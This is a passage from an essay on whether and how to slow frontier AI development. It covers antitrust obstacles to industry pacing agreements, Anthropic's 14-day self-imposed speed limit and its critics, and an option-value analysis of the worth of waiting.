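Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what kind of lead Amodei means. China might have worse models but use them in more factories and vehicles. If the lead determines how cautious America can be, it has to be measured by what one side could do to the other, and coding test scores are a poor guide to that.

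### The antitrust problem

Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a pact to develop better models more slowly looks rather like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of already making an illegal agreement, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

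AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and less antitrust enforcement (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Among critics of corporate power, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also suggested how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

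The companies may not need such a broad exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. A company can also delay its own model without consulting anyone, and a law that sets the same limit for every developer makes a private agreement unnecessary. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to one kind of slowdown, in which the leading companies agree on the pace among themselves. The public also has the most reason to be suspicious of this kind, because those companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

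### What had come of it by December

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but relies on the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and project optimism. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

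Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He reported that outside evaluators had begun work at the company. He also asked for a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier.

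Anthropic has itself adopted a small version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says the wait could grow longer. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) compares the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

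In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. Häggström wants the driver to stop.

Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach the critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hoped for. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. So the criticism is fair for what Anthropic has done so far, but weaker for the law Amodei proposes.

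Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sympathetic. He doubts Amodei's assumption that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, but agrees that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Other companies had promised less in public. Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information, in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, expected that he would have difficulty getting every frontier developer to agree.

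Anthropic's experience shows that a leading company can take a small step alone without investors abandoning it. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. A six-week delay is well within most estimates of America's lead over China, but it may exceed Anthropic's lead over other American companies, which is probably much shorter.

### What it is worth to wait

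The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists worked out the basic theory in a dispute about conservation. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it later, but she can't easily undo development. If she will later know more about what the wilderness is worth, comparing only today's expected benefits makes development look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the lost chance to act on what she learns. This is true even if she isn't averse to risk.

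The payoffs from the earlier section on reasoning by cases can illustrate this for AI. Suppose the dangerous case and the harmless case are equally likely:

| Policy | Dangerous | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate now | −26 | 10 | −8 |
| Hold back for good | −5.6 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | −5.6 | 10 | 2.2 |

Someone who first learns whether AI is dangerous can hold back if it is and accelerate if it is harmless. This is worth 2.2 on average before subtracting the loss from waiting, or 1.0 more than holding back permanently. If waiting settles the question, it is therefore the best policy when the loss is less than 1.0, and it is better than accelerating at once when the loss is less than 10.2.

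People who think AI is probably harmless may also have a reason to wait:

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Best choice without waiting | Highest cost worth paying to learn the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Accelerate | 0.02 |
| 5% | Accelerate | 1.02 |
| 9% | Hold back, by a small margin | 1.82 |
| 50% | Hold back | 1.00 |
| 90% | Hold back | 0.20 |

Information is worth most to someone who is nearly undecided, and worth very little to someone who is almost sure.

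If accelerating were better in both scenarios, learning which one is real would have no value, since it couldn't change the decision. The two-scenario argument therefore implies that nobody should delay at all to find out whether AI is dangerous. Anyone who would hold a model back for a few weeks to test it, and cancel the release if the tests went badly, already rejects that view on a small scale.

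Irreversibility can also count against waiting. A catastrophe and the release of a model that anyone can download are both irreversible, but so is the death of a patient during a delay, and a country may never recover a lead it gives up. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open. With AI that is often the slower one, because a developer that has waited can usually speed up later. The case for speed is stronger when waiting would permanently close off more possibilities than going ahead.

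### When the case for speed returns

The simplest objection to waiting is that a rival may not wait. If the rival is reckless and would gain the lead, the payoffs match the earlier case, where accelerating dominates holding back, so learning more about the danger wouldn't change the choice between the two. This restores the case for speed when the wait is longer than the lead and the rival's system would be more dangerous than one's own, but not when the wait is short. For example, a country that is six months ahead can spend two weeks testing a model and still be ahead.

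Another objection is that people may be able to learn what they need to know only by building the next system. Häggström's driver learns little by stopping if the fog never lifts. Suppose waiting has a one-in-four chance of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing. In the even-odds example, waiting is then better than holding back permanently only if the loss from waiting is less than 0.25. A test that was right 80 per cent of the time would be worth nothing here, because holding back would still be the better choice after a good result, when the chance of danger would be 20 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, the test would be worth about 0.44.

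Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. But next year's models will always resemble the dangerous ones more closely than this year's do, so someone can make his 2023 argument at any date. That argument justifies building the next system when researchers have run out of useful things to learn from the present one. Even then, it supports building one system and stopping to study it, which is slower than building several in a row.

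Pauses may also become permanent. Grace finds the idea that AI research would never restart so wild that she suspects she is missing something. Yet a ban can evidently outlast its usefulness by decades. In one of her own examples, the United States banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

Suppose a permanent ban on harmless AI would reduce its value from 10 to 0. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent should refuse to wait if the chance of getting stuck is above about 11 per cent, even if the delay loses no value. If the chance of danger is 50 per cent and the delay itself loses less than about 5 in value, waiting is better than accelerating immediately, however likely the pause is to become permanent. So fear of a permanent pause restores the case for speed mainly for people who already think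 the danger is small. They could also support pauses that end automatically, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, unless someone renews them.

Finally, coordination may fail because companies don't agree, courts forbid the agreement, or one signatory cheats. In Grace's game, a player who expects the other to build should build too unless disaster is very likely, so a failed agreement can lead someone who favours restraint to race. But trying to reach an agreement carries little risk if nobody has to slow down until the others do. If the attempt fails, a developer can still use test-based limits, publish its safety research, or try to keep pace with its rivals without overtaking them. The failure justifies all-out racing only if each of those options is also worse than going as fast as possible.
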